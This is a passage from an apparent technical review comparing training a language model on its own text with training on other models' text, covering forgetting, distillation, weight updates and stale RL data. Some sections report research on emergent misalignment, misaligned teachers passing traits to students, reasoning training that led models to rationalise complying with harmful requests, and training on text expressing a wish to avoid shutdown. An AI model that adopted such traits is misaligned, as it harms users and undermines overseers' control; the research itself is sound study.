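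These results seem to contradict the finding that on-policy sampling helps most when good responses are rare, but in the length experiments the model could reach those responses gradually. Phi-2 probably couldn't, and a fixed dataset gave it examples it would have been very unlikely to write.

### Another model's pairs in several languages

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B on pairs of responses in seven European languages. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response scoring about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. The researchers then repeated the procedure with responses by aya-3B, a smaller model.

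DPO on aya-3B's pairs improved scores on a set of language benchmarks by at most 1.7 points in any language, and the paper concludes that the gains require on-policy data. The gains from EuroLLM's own pairs were also small, however, at most 1.2 points when the model trained on all seven languages together and 3.6 when it trained on one at a time. The 1.7-point gain was in Danish, where EuroLLM's own pairs gained only 1.1 in joint training. These are the average changes over the seven languages after joint training, in points:

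| Training of EuroLLM-9B | EuroLLM's own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best response only | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Changing who wrote the training text made a large difference to SFT and almost none to DPO. This may be because DPO learns from the contrast between two responses, so a fault that both share has less effect. The learning rate was also 40 times higher for SFT, which may have made the off-policy text more damaging, as in the tuning studies.

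aya-3B was also the weaker model, and it sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes 64 responses to a prompt very similar. Since it was the only outside source that Zhang and colleagues tried, the experiment can't separate authorship from quality or variety. Sampling new pairs throughout training didn't help either. In a small test on Danish, that version stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model, while pairs sampled once gained about 0.6.

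### Do values learned on-policy spread further?

There is very little direct evidence on how on-policy and off-policy data compare for teaching values. A suitable experiment would train one copy of a model on its own text and another on text from a different source, with both texts teaching the same value, then test both copies in situations unlike the training data. *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (Kirkby and O'Neill, 2026) comes close to this design, but it is a small study by a company, Baseten, with one 4-billion-parameter model and 50 test questions.

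The researchers shortened and adapted the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. They trained the student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on safety prompts about violence and privacy, with guidance from a teacher or judge. Only the teacher or judge was given the principles. They then tested the student on a different kind of problem, questions that make no sense, such as one assuming that developers will soon accept every line of code an AI suggests. An honest model should object to the premise. To detect models that object to everything, the researchers rewrote another 50 questions so that they made sense.

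Only one method improved on the starting model at spotting nonsense. In that method the student wrote the responses, and a copy of it with the principles in its prompt scored every token. The student remained willing to answer the sensible questions. The starting model's score did not improve in any of these cases:

- The teacher copy wrote the responses, with the same token-by-token signal.
- The student wrote the responses but received one score for each, through GRPO.
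- The student revised its own responses after criticism, and then trained on them with SFT.

Kirkby and O'Neill infer that values spread only when the text is on-policy and the signal is dense. But their comparison with teacher-written text put off-policy data at a disadvantage, because they used a reverse-KL signal, which worked poorly on such text in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments. The off-policy run might have succeeded with forward KL. It is also unclear how closely spotting a false premise is related to the principles.

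### Reasoning that weakens refusals

Training can also spread unintended behavior. Fine-tuning on long mathematical reasoning improved Ren and colleagues' models in other subjects, but it also made them much more likely to answer harmful requests. Forgetting may partly explain this, but training on the same solutions without the long reasoning did much less harm, so something in the reasoning itself also seems to contribute.

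Before training, the model usually refused harmful requests briefly. Afterwards, it often began with a warning, justified helping ("for educational purposes") and then gave the details. A rule-based search found this kind of rationalising in 6% of the starting model's responses, 31% after training without the long reasoning and 67% after training with it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals. The experiment shows that a general habit can spread from mathematics to safety, but because all of the training text was off-policy, it does not show whether on-policy reasoning would have done the same.

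### Bad traits spread on-policy too

If on-policy training makes values spread further, it could also make bad values spread further. Researchers have studied the spread of bad values mostly through emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The usual test counts only responses that are both harmful and coherent, so a model that has only become worse at writing isn't counted as misaligned.

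On-policy RL can also cause emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code and bad advice on health, law and car maintenance. The model became misaligned outside these areas too. The effect was stronger in a version of the model without safety training, which was not the case in the paper's SFT experiments. The paper suggests that the starting model's behaviour matters more for on-policy methods, which is plausible, since RL can only reinforce what a model already writes.

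In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 trivia questions with confident, obviously wrong answers written by either GPT-4.1 itself or Qwen3-32B. During training, a system prompt told the model to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. When they then asked it unrelated questions with the same system prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. When they changed the system prompt to ask for correct answers, or merely for obvious ones, the model trained on its own text showed no misalignment.

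In this case, on-policy text made the bad trait spread less. The same was true for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. In further tests on those two models, misalignment rose as the training text became less probable under the model. One likely reason is that the system prompt already led GPT-4.1 to write wrong answers, so it had less to learn from its own examples. The researchers sampled the text once, in advance, so the method is closer to Self-SFT than to RL.

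A misaligned teacher can undo this protection. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give harmful answers on one narrow task, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model on harmless prompts. For the two methods that used teacher-written text, they also filtered out misaligned responses. They used the same number of training steps for every method and tuned the learning rate for each. The table shows the percentage of the student's answers to medical and sports questions that were misaligned.

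| Training | Who wrote the text | Lessons on general prompts | Lessons on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 67.2 | 24.5 |

The student picked up most of the teacher's misalignment from general prompts, even when it wrote all the text itself. The original model's misalignment rate was 6.7%, and the teachers averaged 83.3%. To test whether the student was reinforcing its own occasional misaligned responses, Askin and colleagues removed those responses before each update, but the student became just as misaligned. A developer who only inspects the training text could therefore miss the problem, because the student learns the trait from the teacher's scores.

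The choice of prompts mattered far more than whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. Training on mathematics problems transferred much less misalignment, although there were six times as many of them. In another test, on Qwen3-14B, the researchers varied the teacher and the author of the text separately, using two models that they had misaligned on different tasks. Changing the teacher moved the student's average misalignment from about 52% to about 15%, while changing the author moved it by one to four points. This suggests that the student's values depend more on which model scores the text than on which model writes it, though the test didn't include on-policy data because neither author was the student.

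Good behaviour spread more completely than bad in these experiments. When the teacher was aligned and the student misaligned, all three methods brought the student back close to the original model's level, whereas misaligned teachers never made their students quite as bad as themselves. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain this. Restoring values that a model recently had is probably easier than teaching it new ones, so we can infer little from this result about how far a new value would spread.

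## Diagnostic experiments: what is lost when a model trains on another model's text

A model that scores lower on an old test after fine-tuning may have lost the ability, or may still have it but approach the test less well. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) argued early on that the ability often survives. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, the paper proposed that a fine-tuned model misjudges which task a prompt calls for, and that a carefully chosen prompt can bring the old behaviour back. *HyperRepair* (2026) lists several later studies that trace some declines to how a model uses knowledge it still has. If these studies are right, training on another model's text may do less permanent harm than the benchmark scores suggest.

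### Everyday chat and hard mathematics

In the LessWrong study that introduced the pirate text, Sebastian Prasanna and colleagues (2026) looked at what off-model SFT damages. They used LoRA to train students on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday chat prompts, then gave each student 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 and a harder set of olympiad problems.

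The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. On the two mathematics sets, some did much worse, though the drop varied a lot by student and teacher. Within MATH-500, the drop was larger on harder problems. With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the smaller drops may be noise.

The training text contained almost no mathematics, and removing the few simple sums in it made no difference. An MMLU answer in this test is a single token, while an olympiad problem usually takes a long chain of reasoning. The training therefore seems to have harmed the students' reasoning more than their knowledge.

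### Weak teachers, surprising text and noisy weights

Imitation of a weak teacher does not fully explain why the students got worse. A student trained on the chat answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model might learn to perform at that model's level in everything, but Qwen students also got worse after training on answers by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are far stronger than they are. A line fitted across all the pairs predicted a substantial drop even when teacher and student were equally good. The teacher's ability may still play some part, since the Llama models were poor at mathematics and their text tended to do the most harm. Without them, however, the correlation fell to 0.389, which accounts for about 15% of the variation.

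The damage does not seem to come mainly from surprising text causing large, erratic changes in the model. Prasanna and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the damage and the perplexity of the teacher's text under the student. They also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher, which had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less damage.

A number can be surprising without giving the model much to correct, so this result need not contradict the experiments in which skipping unlikely tokens reduced forgetting. A student that assigns similar probabilities to all the numbers that could come next is already as unsure as it should be, like the model with 20 equally likely tokens in the IDFT example. Another model's phrasing often contradicts a confident prediction, which gives the student more to correct, but perplexity doesn't distinguish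 the two cases. The number lists also differ from chat answers in that they contain no reasoning.

If SFT in effect added random noise to the weights, a student should get worse everywhere. To test this, Prasanna and colleagues trained students on an even mixture of the students' own answers, labelled "mode A" in the system prompt, and a teacher's answers, labelled "mode B". The students then did worse at mathematics under the mode B label, but as well as before under the mode A label. Because the weights were the same in both cases, general damage to them can't explain the drop. But the test doesn't show that mathematical ability always survives off-model training, because half of the training text was the students' own and may have protected it.

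### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

Prasanna and colleagues favour the explanation that off-model SFT pushes a student into a reasoning style it is bad at using. By style they mean a model's problem-solving habits, including its phrasing, the order of its steps, and how it breaks down a problem and checks the result. Qwen models, for example, normally set out their mathematics with LaTeX and headings, but stopped after training on Llama's chat answers. The Qwen models had learned to reason in their own style during earlier training, so they had little practice at reasoning in Llama's.

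The researchers call each piece of evidence for this weak by itself. The strongest is that the damage is easy to undo. They took students that had trained on Llama's text and trained them on a few chat answers the same students had written before that training. This usually restored most of the lost mathematical ability quickly. A few everyday chat answers can't teach olympiad mathematics, so the ability must still have been there. It is less clear that the students' style had changed, because training on old answers pulls a model back towards its starting point in every respect.

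A more specific test left the student's weights unchanged. The researchers started the damaged Qwen student's solution with some text from the original Qwen model and let the student finish it. As this opening got longer, the student's scores rose much faster than a Llama model's did. An opening from a model that is better at math helps any model, but the student's faster improvement suggests that Qwen's text also returned it to a way of working that it could still use.

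Students also lost less when their reasoning was switched off during training. Two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning were trained this way on the teacher's answers. When tested with reasoning switched back on, they did better than students trained in the usual way.

The last piece of evidence is mixed. The researchers put ten of the teacher's answers into the prompt during training and removed them for the test. The examples were meant to elicit the teacher's style, so that training would make less of a lasting change to the student's own. This prevented some of the damage in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and in DeepSeek-V3.1, but was less effective in two other students. Using ten answers from a different model instead never helped.

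Most of the damage was shallow, but some students did not recover fully. When the damaged student could make up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, the gap between it and the original narrowed but didn't close. RL on olympiad problems restored the scores of some students but not others. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the Qwen students recovered completely on their own text, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama student remained partly impaired and did worse in both labelled modes.

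### The same content in another model's words

In the chat experiments, changing the teacher also changed the content of the answers. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) held the content more nearly constant in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. GPT-4.1 wrote responses showing concern for animal welfare or a wish to avoid being shut down. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote them to bring out the reasons. Students trained on their own rewrites kept more of their accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, than students trained on GPT-4.1's rewrites. They also picked up the intended trait less strongly, so part of the benefit may come from learning less.

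Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family as the student, preserved GPQA accuracy about as well as the student's own rewrites, but rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 reduced it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which training on solutions by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model. That comparison is less controlled, because the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, while the Qwen model was only pretrained and had fewer trained behaviors to lose.

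De la Fuente and Conmy also tested whether replay could repair the damage. Training Qwen3-32B on Claude's responses, written from a particular philosophical outlook, had lowered its GPQA accuracy. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts from the start recovered most of the loss and kept the new behaviour. Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not restore GPQA accuracy, so extra training on general prompts was not enough. When they added a small amount of Qwen's answers only after the other training, GPQA accuracy recovered but the new behaviour faded.

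*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that style alone can cause forgetting in a simple classifier, even when every demonstration is correct. The classifier starts with perfect accuracy on an old task and no style preference. If the teacher favours a style more strongly for one class of answer than for the other, SFT on a new task can shift the classifier's style and cause errors on the old task. RL on the classifier's own samples does not cause this shift. The proof requires particular conditions on the prompts, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but does not establish how common it is in large models.

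### Pirate talk and Self-SFT

The students' own pirate text was off-policy but not off-model, and training on it did little or no damage except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate talk. De la Fuente and Conmy chose the word "off-model" for much the same reason. Their student's rewrites of GPT-4.1's responses were also off-policy, but training on them did relatively little harm.

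This result is also some evidence against the style hypothesis, since pirate talk is not a familiar style. The hypothesis could still hold if the vocabulary changed but the student broke problems down and checked them in its usual way. That is plausible, but it makes "reasoning style" harder to define. A measure of style that could predict the damage in advance would make the hypothesis easier to test.

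A bigger puzzle is how to square the pirates with Self-SFT. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, small models trained on their own correct answers lost as many as 35 points on other tasks. Those answers were surely closer to the models' ordinary output than pirate talk is. Several differences between the experiments could explain the results:

- **Learning rate.** Chen and colleagues' default was 1 × 10⁻⁴, and Self-SFT forgot less at a tenth of that. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found the same sensitivity with another model's answers. The pirate study also used LoRA, as did an earlier experiment in which training on a model's own correct answers did little harm.
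- **Task.** Self-SFT trained each model on one kind of prompt, such as number puzzles, which can teach it to treat every prompt that way. Alpaca's prompts cover many subjects, so a student that trains on them also practises a wide range of its usual behaviour.
- **Filtering.** Self-SFT keeps only correct answers, which favours the prompts a model already handles well. But Thinking Machines saw instruction-following decline after SFT on a model's unfiltered answers, so filtering isn't necessary for the damage.
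- **Number of passes.** Self-SFT went through the same small set of samples twice. A second pass repeats whatever accidents the sample contains, while fresh samples would tend to average them out. Iterative-SFT drew new samples for each epoch and forgot little.

The learning rate and the narrow task seem the most likely causes, because changing the rate directly reduced forgetting and the worst losses followed training on a single kind of prompt. The tests also differ, since Chen and colleagues' average drop includes refusals of harmful requests, which the pirate study didn't measure. A student model could keep its mathematical ability and still refuse fewer such requests. To test these explanations, one could have a model solve number puzzles in pirate talk, then train it on the results at both learning rates.

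It matters which model wrote the training text, because another model's text tends to do a particular kind of harm that the model's own text can repair. But a model's own text can also do harm if the training is rough.

### Hidden first, erased later

Knowledge that survives the start of fine-tuning can still disappear if training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tracked this in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar whose rules the researchers knew in full. They deleted half of the rules and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the other half.

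The model soon stopped using the deleted rules in its own writing, but when they appeared earlier in a sequence, it could still interpret them and predict what came next. Its internal representations of the rules stayed almost the same until it had trained for orders of magnitude more steps, and it lost the ability to interpret them only then. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar separation between writing and interpreting.

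The two stages depend differently on the learning rate η. The behaviour disappears after a number of steps proportional to 1/η. The later erosion comes from noise in the updates, which moves the weights at random. A random walk of t steps, each of size η, covers a distance of about η√t, so reaching a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

This gives another reason why low learning rates protect old abilities. At a tenth of the learning rate, a model takes ten times as many steps to change its behaviour but a hundred times as many to erode its representations. By the time its behaviour has changed as much, its weights have drifted randomly only about a third as far (0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32). The grammar experiments used only SFT and introduced no new rules, so they don't show whether on-policy text would slow the erosion.

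Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that forgetting can reverse by itself. They trained a transformer on invented biographies in two groups, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled those in group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then declined slowly and permanently.

Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to structure that all the facts share, which makes early updates shift every stored fact in the same direction. The model then gives answers typical of group B even for people in group A, although the facts about A keep their positions relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift starts to interfere with them, and further training removes it. Smaller changes to individual facts continue to accumulate and cause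 the lasting loss. Subtracting the shared shift from the transformer eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts.

The quick repair of the off-model students looks like this early, reversible stage, but the comparison is only an analogy, because the biographies test single facts and the students struggled mainly with long reasoning. Both results show that one benchmark score isn't enough to determine whether a model has lost an ability. Researchers could check with little compute by training the model briefly on the starting model's own text and rerunning the benchmark.

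### Sparse updates

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after RL, preference training or SFT. RL and preference training left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the layers. When the researchers repeated two of the runs and updated only those weights, the resulting models were nearly identical to those from the original runs and performed at least as well.

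They suggested that this might be why RL preserves old abilities, and that it comes mainly from training on text close to the model's own. Their comparison of methods supports the link with the text:

| Training | Is the text close to the model's own? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| The same, with new answers each round | Yes | 69.4% |
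| Ordinary SFT | No | 6.8% |
| DPO on unfamiliar pairs (Zephyr) | No | 7.7% |
| DPO after SFT on the same kind of data | Yes | 81.4% |

The recipe in the top row left most weights unchanged, but Self-SFT, which is nearly the same recipe, caused severe forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Although the models and settings differ, these results suggest that a sparse update does not necessarily mean good retention.

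Some of the sparsity also comes from rounding. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000003, typical of a low learning rate, leaves the stored weight unchanged. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

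*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also identifies small learning rates as a dominant cause of sparse weight updates. The RL gradients are usually not sparse, but the common optimiser Adam rescales them, so the size of a step depends mostly on the learning rate and on how consistently the gradients point in one direction. SFT runs often use higher learning rates than RL runs, which may explain part of the difference in sparsity.

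### Away from the principal directions

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but argue that it hides a real pattern. Using a measure suited to bfloat16, they found that RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the RL learning rate. However, five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms tended to change the same weights. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 58%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The training software also kept its running totals in 32-bit precision, so repeated small updates in one direction should eventually have shown up.

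Zhu and colleagues located the changes by splitting each weight matrix into directions ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. The strongest are its principal directions. RL left these nearly unchanged and mostly avoided the weights that contribute most to them, while SFT rotated them much more. This held for a pair of models with similar mathematics scores. Zhu and colleagues argue that this happens because each on-policy update changes the model's outputs only slightly, and the pretrained model's structure then steers the update away from its most sensitive directions.

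They tested the second part by rotating the weights in two layers of a Qwen model without changing its outputs. The overlap between its updates and those of an ordinary RL run fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in the others. Which weights are updated therefore depends on how the weights are arranged in the starting model. But the rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and rounding hides fewer updates to small weights, so numerical precision could account for part of this result too.

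The mathematics doesn't single out on-policy data either. For a matrix W and an update ΔW, the rotation of the principal directions obeys

sin(angle) ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / gap

where ‖ΔW‖ is the size of the update and the gap is the difference in strength between the weakest principal direction and the next one down. If the gap is 1 and the update has size 0.1, the directions can turn by at most about 6 degrees. This is true of any small update, including one from SFT at a low learning rate. Models trained with DPO and SimPO showed the same pattern as the RL models, although those methods can use text that other models wrote.

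Zhu and colleagues found evidence that the pattern of weight changes affects how well RL learns a new task. RL worked worst when they let it change only the principal weights, and nearly as well as usual when it could change only the non-principal weights and the small ones, together about 70% of the total. The evidence linking the pattern to forgetting is weaker, since in ParityMNIST, measures of weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did. Comparing SFT and RL runs in 32-bit precision, with updates of equal size, would show whether the source of the text affects the direction of the change or only its size.

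## Evidence from large-scale training: stale data, cost and limits

Most of the experiments so far used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Companies train much larger ones, and sampling from them is expensive, so developers must decide how much fresh on-policy data is worth paying for. Their technical reports describe these choices but seldom include tests of the alternatives.

### Merging specialist models

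On-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own text, has become a common late stage of training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the largest Qwen3 models in four stages of SFT and RL. The Qwen team trained six smaller models on teachers' responses and then by on-policy distillation. This process took about a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage training.

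The comparison of distillation with RL that Thinking Machines cited comes from the same report. The student writes its own text in both methods, so the comparison shows how much compute a teacher's token-by-token scores can save. It doesn't test whether on-policy data is better than off-policy data.

In 2026, many developers used the method to merge specialist models. They trained copies of one model on different subjects, such as mathematics, coding and safety, and then used the copies as teachers for a single student. The teacher for each prompt is usually the specialist in its subject. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced a stage of RL on mixed subjects with distillation from more than ten teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, *Motif 3* (2026) seven, the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) five and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) two.

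KAT-Coder's developers wanted to avoid a "see-saw effect", in which improving performance in one subject worsens it in another. Solar's developers wanted to avoid the exposure bias that comes with SFT on teachers' text. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) give organisational reasons in *MOPD*: separate teams can develop the specialists in parallel, and a failed run affects only one specialist.

Hosting the teachers takes additional memory. Solar's twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each and don't fit on the accelerators together, so the system swaps them in one at a time. DeepSeek's system stores each teacher's final hidden state for every token and recalculates the probabilities for the whole vocabulary when they're needed for training.

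This adoption is weak evidence about why the method works. Companies may choose it for its price or convenience, and few reports include a comparison with a student trained in the same way on the teachers' text.

### Repairing damage from earlier stages

Some developers use on-policy distillation to restore skills that a model lost earlier in training. The model in *GLM-5* (2026) went through SFT and several rounds of RL with different aims, which can gradually erode earlier skills. In a final stage, the last checkpoints from earlier stages served as its teachers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar method, with the strongest checkpoint for each type of benchmark as a teacher. It reports that RL with checkable rewards had shortened the model's reasoning, which can hurt mathematics, and that RL on human preferences could weaken instruction-following.

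Much of this damage arose during RL, on the models' own rollouts, so on-policy data did not prevent it. On-policy distillation can also cause forgetting. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learned several subjects in sequence by this method, and its score on one logic benchmark fell from 43.2 to 30.6 during the coding stage. Replay that pulled the student towards an earlier version of itself raised its average score.

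*Agentic-OPD* (2026) found that older checkpoints from an RL run solved many tasks that the selected checkpoint missed. Some of these differences may be luck, because several checkpoints together get more attempts than one. But distillation from the older checkpoints improved overall performance in all five domains tested, while reducing it on some tasks.

### Comparing the teachers' text with the student's

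Ma and colleagues compared ways of merging three specialists based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. In this table, 0 is the student's score before merging and 1 is the specialist's.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction-following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the specialists' text | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| RL on all three subjects together | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
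| On-policy distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Most of the advantage over SFT comes from software engineering, where a task can take up to 50 rounds of interaction. Imitation learning theory predicts that off-policy training will do worst on long tasks like these. However, the SFT student learned from written tokens, while the distilled student learned from the teachers' probabilities, so the source of the text may not explain the whole gap.

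Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, removed that difference by using the same loss on both kinds of text. Their six specialists had moved much further from the shared starting model. Training on the specialists' text recovered 24.2% of the specialists' average gain, and training on the student's text recovered 30.0%. In raw benchmark scores, the gap was only 0.2 points. On agentic business tasks, which also involve long responses, training on the specialists' text scored higher, 73.2 against 69.3.

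Liang and colleagues blame that poor agentic result on averaging the loss over all tokens, which gives long responses the most weight. They weighted the specialists equally, chose prompts that a specialist could solve and the student couldn't, and started from an average of all the models' parameters. They also added a frozen copy of that starting point as an extra teacher. Together these changes raised recovery to 91.3%, and a short final stage brought it to 97.0%. Without the frozen copy, the result was 30.5 points lower, a drop about five times the difference between the two sources of text. The main ablations all used the student's text, so they don't show how much the same changes would help off-policy training.

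Weak baselines are also a problem here. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reran comparisons from four earlier studies and found that tuning improved SFT by 1.3 to 6.9 points. Keeping only the teachers' successful responses added another 7.0 and 4.4 points in two of the comparisons and made little difference in the others. This filtering helped on-policy methods less.

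The choice of teacher can also outweigh the benefits of on-policy text. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, a student model scored 54.5% on AIME 2026 before distillation and 65.3% after distillation from a mathematics specialist. When they replaced the specialist with the much stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student scored only 51.6%, and with another version of the loss its score fell to 0.4%. The new teacher's predictions were much further from the student's, with a starting KL divergence of about 0.19 per token instead of 0.04. The Qwen team successfully distilled from large teachers, perhaps because their students had first trained on teachers' responses.

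The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) contains a milder example. The student matched or beat its RL-trained teachers on several benchmarks. But on BrowseComp, a test of web research, the best teacher was trained with SFT, and the student's score rose from 42.5 to 45.4, only about a third of the way to the teacher's 51.7.

### Why large-scale RL is never fully on-policy

Sampling takes up much of the time in RL, so developers try to get more than one update from each batch of rollouts. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from an older version of the model. The Qwen team found that this kind of off-policy training made better use of their samples.

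Rollouts can also arrive late. An agent may take minutes to finish one task and hours to finish another, and waiting for the slowest rollout would leave expensive hardware idle. GLM-5's developers therefore use some machines to generate rollouts continuously while others train the model. The generating machines receive new parameters every few updates, so a single long rollout can contain text from several versions of the model.

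Even with identical parameters, the program that samples text and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, and small differences can do a lot of damage. GLM-5 attends to a selected subset of earlier tokens, and some fast selection routines don't always return the same subset for the same input. With these routines, performance dropped sharply after a few RL steps. A slower, deterministic routine fixed the problem.

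### Importance ratios and clipping

The usual correction for old data is an importance ratio, which compares the current model with the one that wrote the token:

r = π_current(token) / π_old(token)

Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current model gives it 0.3, a ratio of 1.5. The token appears in 20% of the old samples but would appear in 30% of new ones, so counting each appearance 1.5 times corrects for the difference.

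A large ratio can produce a large, unreliable update, so PPO and GRPO clip it, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. For each token they maximise

min( r · A, clip(r) · A )

where A is the advantage. If A is 1, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. Raising the token's probability further would leave this value unchanged, so the token stops contributing to the update. If A is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.5. Clipping then has no effect, and training continues to make the token less probable.

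A token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token, but not for the fact that the old model wrote the text before it. A full correction would also multiply by the ratios of all the preceding tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, so a few responses could dominate the batch. Correcting each token separately is less exact but much more stable.

GLM-5's developers also discard some data. In reasoning RL, they ignore tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of two between the training and sampling programs. In agentic RL, they ignore tokens whose probability ratio falls outside a set range, and discard a rollout if any part of it came from a version of the model that is too old.

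### How stale can the data be?

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, designed a method for old data that needs neither ratios nor clipping. It starts from the best policy for RL with a KL penalty, but the penalty measures distance from the model that wrote the rollouts, not from the starting model. That policy satisfies

β · log( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) = r(y) − V

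where r(y) is now the reward and V is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the old model's responses. The method, OAPL, minimises the squared difference between the two sides. The best policy satisfies this equation for every response, so the target is the same whichever model wrote the data.

If one of four responses is correct and β is 1, V is about 0.36. The correct response should become 1.9 times as probable as it was under the old model, and each wrong one 0.7 times as probable. These targets stay fixed during further updates on the same batch, so the updates don't keep pushing the probabilities apart.

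Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics and refreshed the model that generated the training data only every 50 updates. OAPL beat GRPO on three sets of competition problems, although GRPO's data was at most one update old. Training also stayed stable when they refreshed the model every 100 updates.

For coding, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on only two batches of stored responses, with a lag of about 400 updates. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained with GRPO from the same starting point, and used about 200,000 samples compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. The comparison somewhat favours OAPL, because the researchers reported the best of four checkpoints and couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

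These results show that RL doesn't need fresh samples at every step to learn a task well. They don't show whether stale data causes more forgetting, because the benchmarks covered only the subjects the model was trained on. The stale data also came from earlier versions of the same model, and the loss kept the new model close to those versions. Training on text from a different model could have different effects.

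By contrast, SFT needed continual sampling in the experiment that trained a reasoning model on its own short, correct answers. OAPL tolerates more delay, perhaps because it also learns from wrong answers and accounts for the old model's probabilities.

### Successes that the model never samples

Fresh or stale, a model's own rollouts can teach it to succeed only if some of them succeed. Suppose its chance of solving a problem is 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one success in eight rollouts is

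1 − 0.9999⁸ ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%

It would take about 6,900 rollouts to have an even chance of seeing a correct answer. Until one appears, GRPO learns nothing from the problem if only correct answers are rewarded. The model may still improve by practising on easier problems, or from a reward that gives partial credit, as in the jigsaw experiments.

Developers often remove such problems to save compute. In their coding experiment, Ritter and colleagues dropped every prompt that the model failed eight times. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same filter for image-and-text prompts, with a threshold of 16 failures. These filters also discard useful problems. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row, and a 19% chance of failing it 16 times in a row.

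### Adding outside demonstrations

Demonstrations can teach behaviour that a model almost never produces. Zhao and colleagues call this "effective support expansion", as opposed to "policy reshaping", which improves behaviour the model can already reach. The simplest approach is SFT on demonstrations before RL. The Qwen team did this with their large models, using filtered responses, many of them written by another model, QwQ-32B. They kept this stage short to teach basic patterns of reasoning without limiting what the models could discover during RL.

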